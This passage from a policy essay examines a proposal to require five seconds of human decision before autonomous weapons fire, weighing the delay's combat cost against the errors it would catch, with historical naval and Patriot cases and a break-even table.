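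In the duel formula, such measures lower the enemy's kill rate during the wait. If both sides have a kill rate of 0.1 per second and one waits five seconds before firing, its chance of winning is 30 percent. Smoke or jamming that halves the enemy's rate during the wait raises that chance to 39 percent, and reducing the rate by 90 percent raises it to 48 percent. Firing chaff automatically might have saved *Sheffield*, whose crew never fired any.

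Measures meant to be harmless, such as chaff, jamming and smoke, can still cause harm. On May 25, 1982, three weeks after the attack on *Sheffield*, chaff from British warships apparently diverted an Exocet missile, which then hit the merchant ship *Atlantic Conveyor* and killed 12 men. Jamming can cut off friendly drones and disrupt the navigation of civilian aircraft. Smoke may hide the target from the operator who has to check it. Using these measures also reveals a force's position, so they are of little use in an ambush.

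Automatic warnings also gain time, by giving the other side a chance to show whether it is hostile. A turret can sound a siren and turn on a light, and a ship can call an unknown aircraft by radio. The warning has to reach the people concerned, and software could avoid *Vincennes*'s mistake with the radio frequency by transmitting on every channel. If the aircraft turns away, the ship has no need to fire, but if it flies on, it may be hostile or may have a broken radio.

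Software might also send only doubtful cases to a person for approval. Targeting experts cited by The Straits Times hope that automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag odd targets for human review. This would add almost no delay for other targets. It works only if the software assigns low confidence to its errors, and Americans for Responsible Innovation gives reasons to doubt that it does. Machine-learning systems can be wrong with high confidence in places unlike those in their training data. The image-recognition software in the Maven targeting system was trained mainly on images from Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until the military added new images.

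### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress, much as the government does for covert action and some cyber operations. The law would exempt defensive systems for which any delay is unworkable.

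The group wants the minimum to give operators at least a chance to see that the machine is wrong, and to make human control the norm, so that anyone who wants to remove the person has to justify it. The second purpose is more convincing. An auditor can check a weapon's log for a five-second gap, but cannot easily check for "appropriate levels of human judgment," which can mean almost anything.

A companion proposal would require AI systems to pass a certification before the Pentagon signs a contract. Each system would come with a document listing its training data, the conditions in which testers validated it, its known failures and the uses to avoid. The certification would add no delay during a fight. Maven's users could have learned its limits from such a document before they relied on it in Ukraine.

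The published outline of the minimum leaves open three questions whose answers would change what the law does. One is whether the weapon may fire if nobody responds. The proposal's title refers to a human in the loop, which suggests that the weapon must not fire, but a "decision window" could also be a countdown to an automatic shot. In that case, a drone whose radio link has been cut could wait five seconds for an operator who can't answer and then attack.

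The delay also depends on when the five seconds begin. If they begin when the software recommends a target, they can run while the turret is turning or the drone is approaching, and the force may lose no time. If they begin when the weapon is ready to fire, they delay the shot by the full five seconds. It is also unclear whether several five-second windows may run at once. If they may, an operator who receives ten recommendations together would have half a second for each, although the log would show five seconds for every shot.

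### Is five seconds long enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation concludes from research on attention that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding improves more slowly after about seven. In one of its two main sources, a 2017 driving experiment, Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting one to 20 seconds and asked them to place the cars on a plan. Accuracy stopped improving at around seven to 12 seconds, but judgments of the cars' relative speed were still improving at 20.

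The experiment suggests that an operator who looks up from another task could work out roughly where things are in five seconds. It gives little reason to think the operator could also judge what those things are and what they are about to do. Placing cars on a plan is easier than telling whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel, and nobody had tried to fool the drivers.

A stronger objection comes from the proposal itself, which calls the difference between automatic and manual operation meaningless when a crew has ten seconds or less, and cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. If that is true of ten seconds, it must be true of five. The group calls its five-second figure the lower limit of what is possible, not a good length for a check. One of its examples is also doubtful. The proposal says the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, but Britain's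 board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute.

The break-even rule allows a rough comparison of different minimums. Suppose half of all contacts are hostile, the weapon would fire on 10 percent of the harmless ones if nobody checked, and both sides can fire at once. The catch rates are the invented ones used earlier, in which the operator catches nothing in the first three seconds. The last two columns show how many of the force's own losses one wrong shot must count as.

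| Minimum wait | Errors caught | Break-even weight, kill rates of 0.1 | Break-even weight, kill rates of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| 5 seconds | 18% | 11 | 1.3 |
| 7 seconds | 33% | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 seconds | 50% | 6.3 | 0.95 |

A ten-second wait loses more fights than a five-second one, but it prevents so many more wrong shots that the force loses fewer fights for each one prevented. With only five seconds, the operator spends most of the wait working out what they are being asked to decide. If the operator has been watching the target and can start checking at once, they catch 39 percent of the errors in the same five seconds, and the break-even weights fall to 5.0 and 0.62.

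### Can a force afford it?

As the duel formula showed, a five-second delay makes almost no difference in a slow fight but is nearly always fatal in a corridor. How much the delay matters for the proposal depends on which fights the law would still cover after its exclusions.

Missile defense would presumably be exempt, as would defense of a base against a large swarm. This is sensible because a ship facing one fast sea-skimming missile might have six seconds to decide, which leaves a margin of one second, and a ship facing four would have no margin.

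Most of the remaining cases are attacks, where the delay usually matters little because few targets get away in five seconds. The pilot of a drone that locks onto its target can take those five seconds before locking on. A drone that has already lost its link and has no approved target would need a waiver or would have to turn back.

Sudden encounters on the ground are the difficult exception. The exclusion for defensive systems may not cover a robot that meets a rifleman in a building it has entered to attack. Commanders would probably ask for waivers for these encounters first. A robot is also most likely to meet civilians in these fights, so granting the waivers would relax the law where a wrong shot is easiest to make. A force that is willing to lose robots could still keep the minimum.

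A better rule might count how long an operator has had the target in view. Congress could, for example, require ten seconds of viewing before any approval, and let those seconds pass while the weapon is still flying, turning or out of the enemy's reach. A force with good sensors would then lose little or no time in most attacks, and its operators would have longer to check the target than the five-second minimum provides. Software can log when the target first appeared on the screen, but not whether the operator was looking at it.
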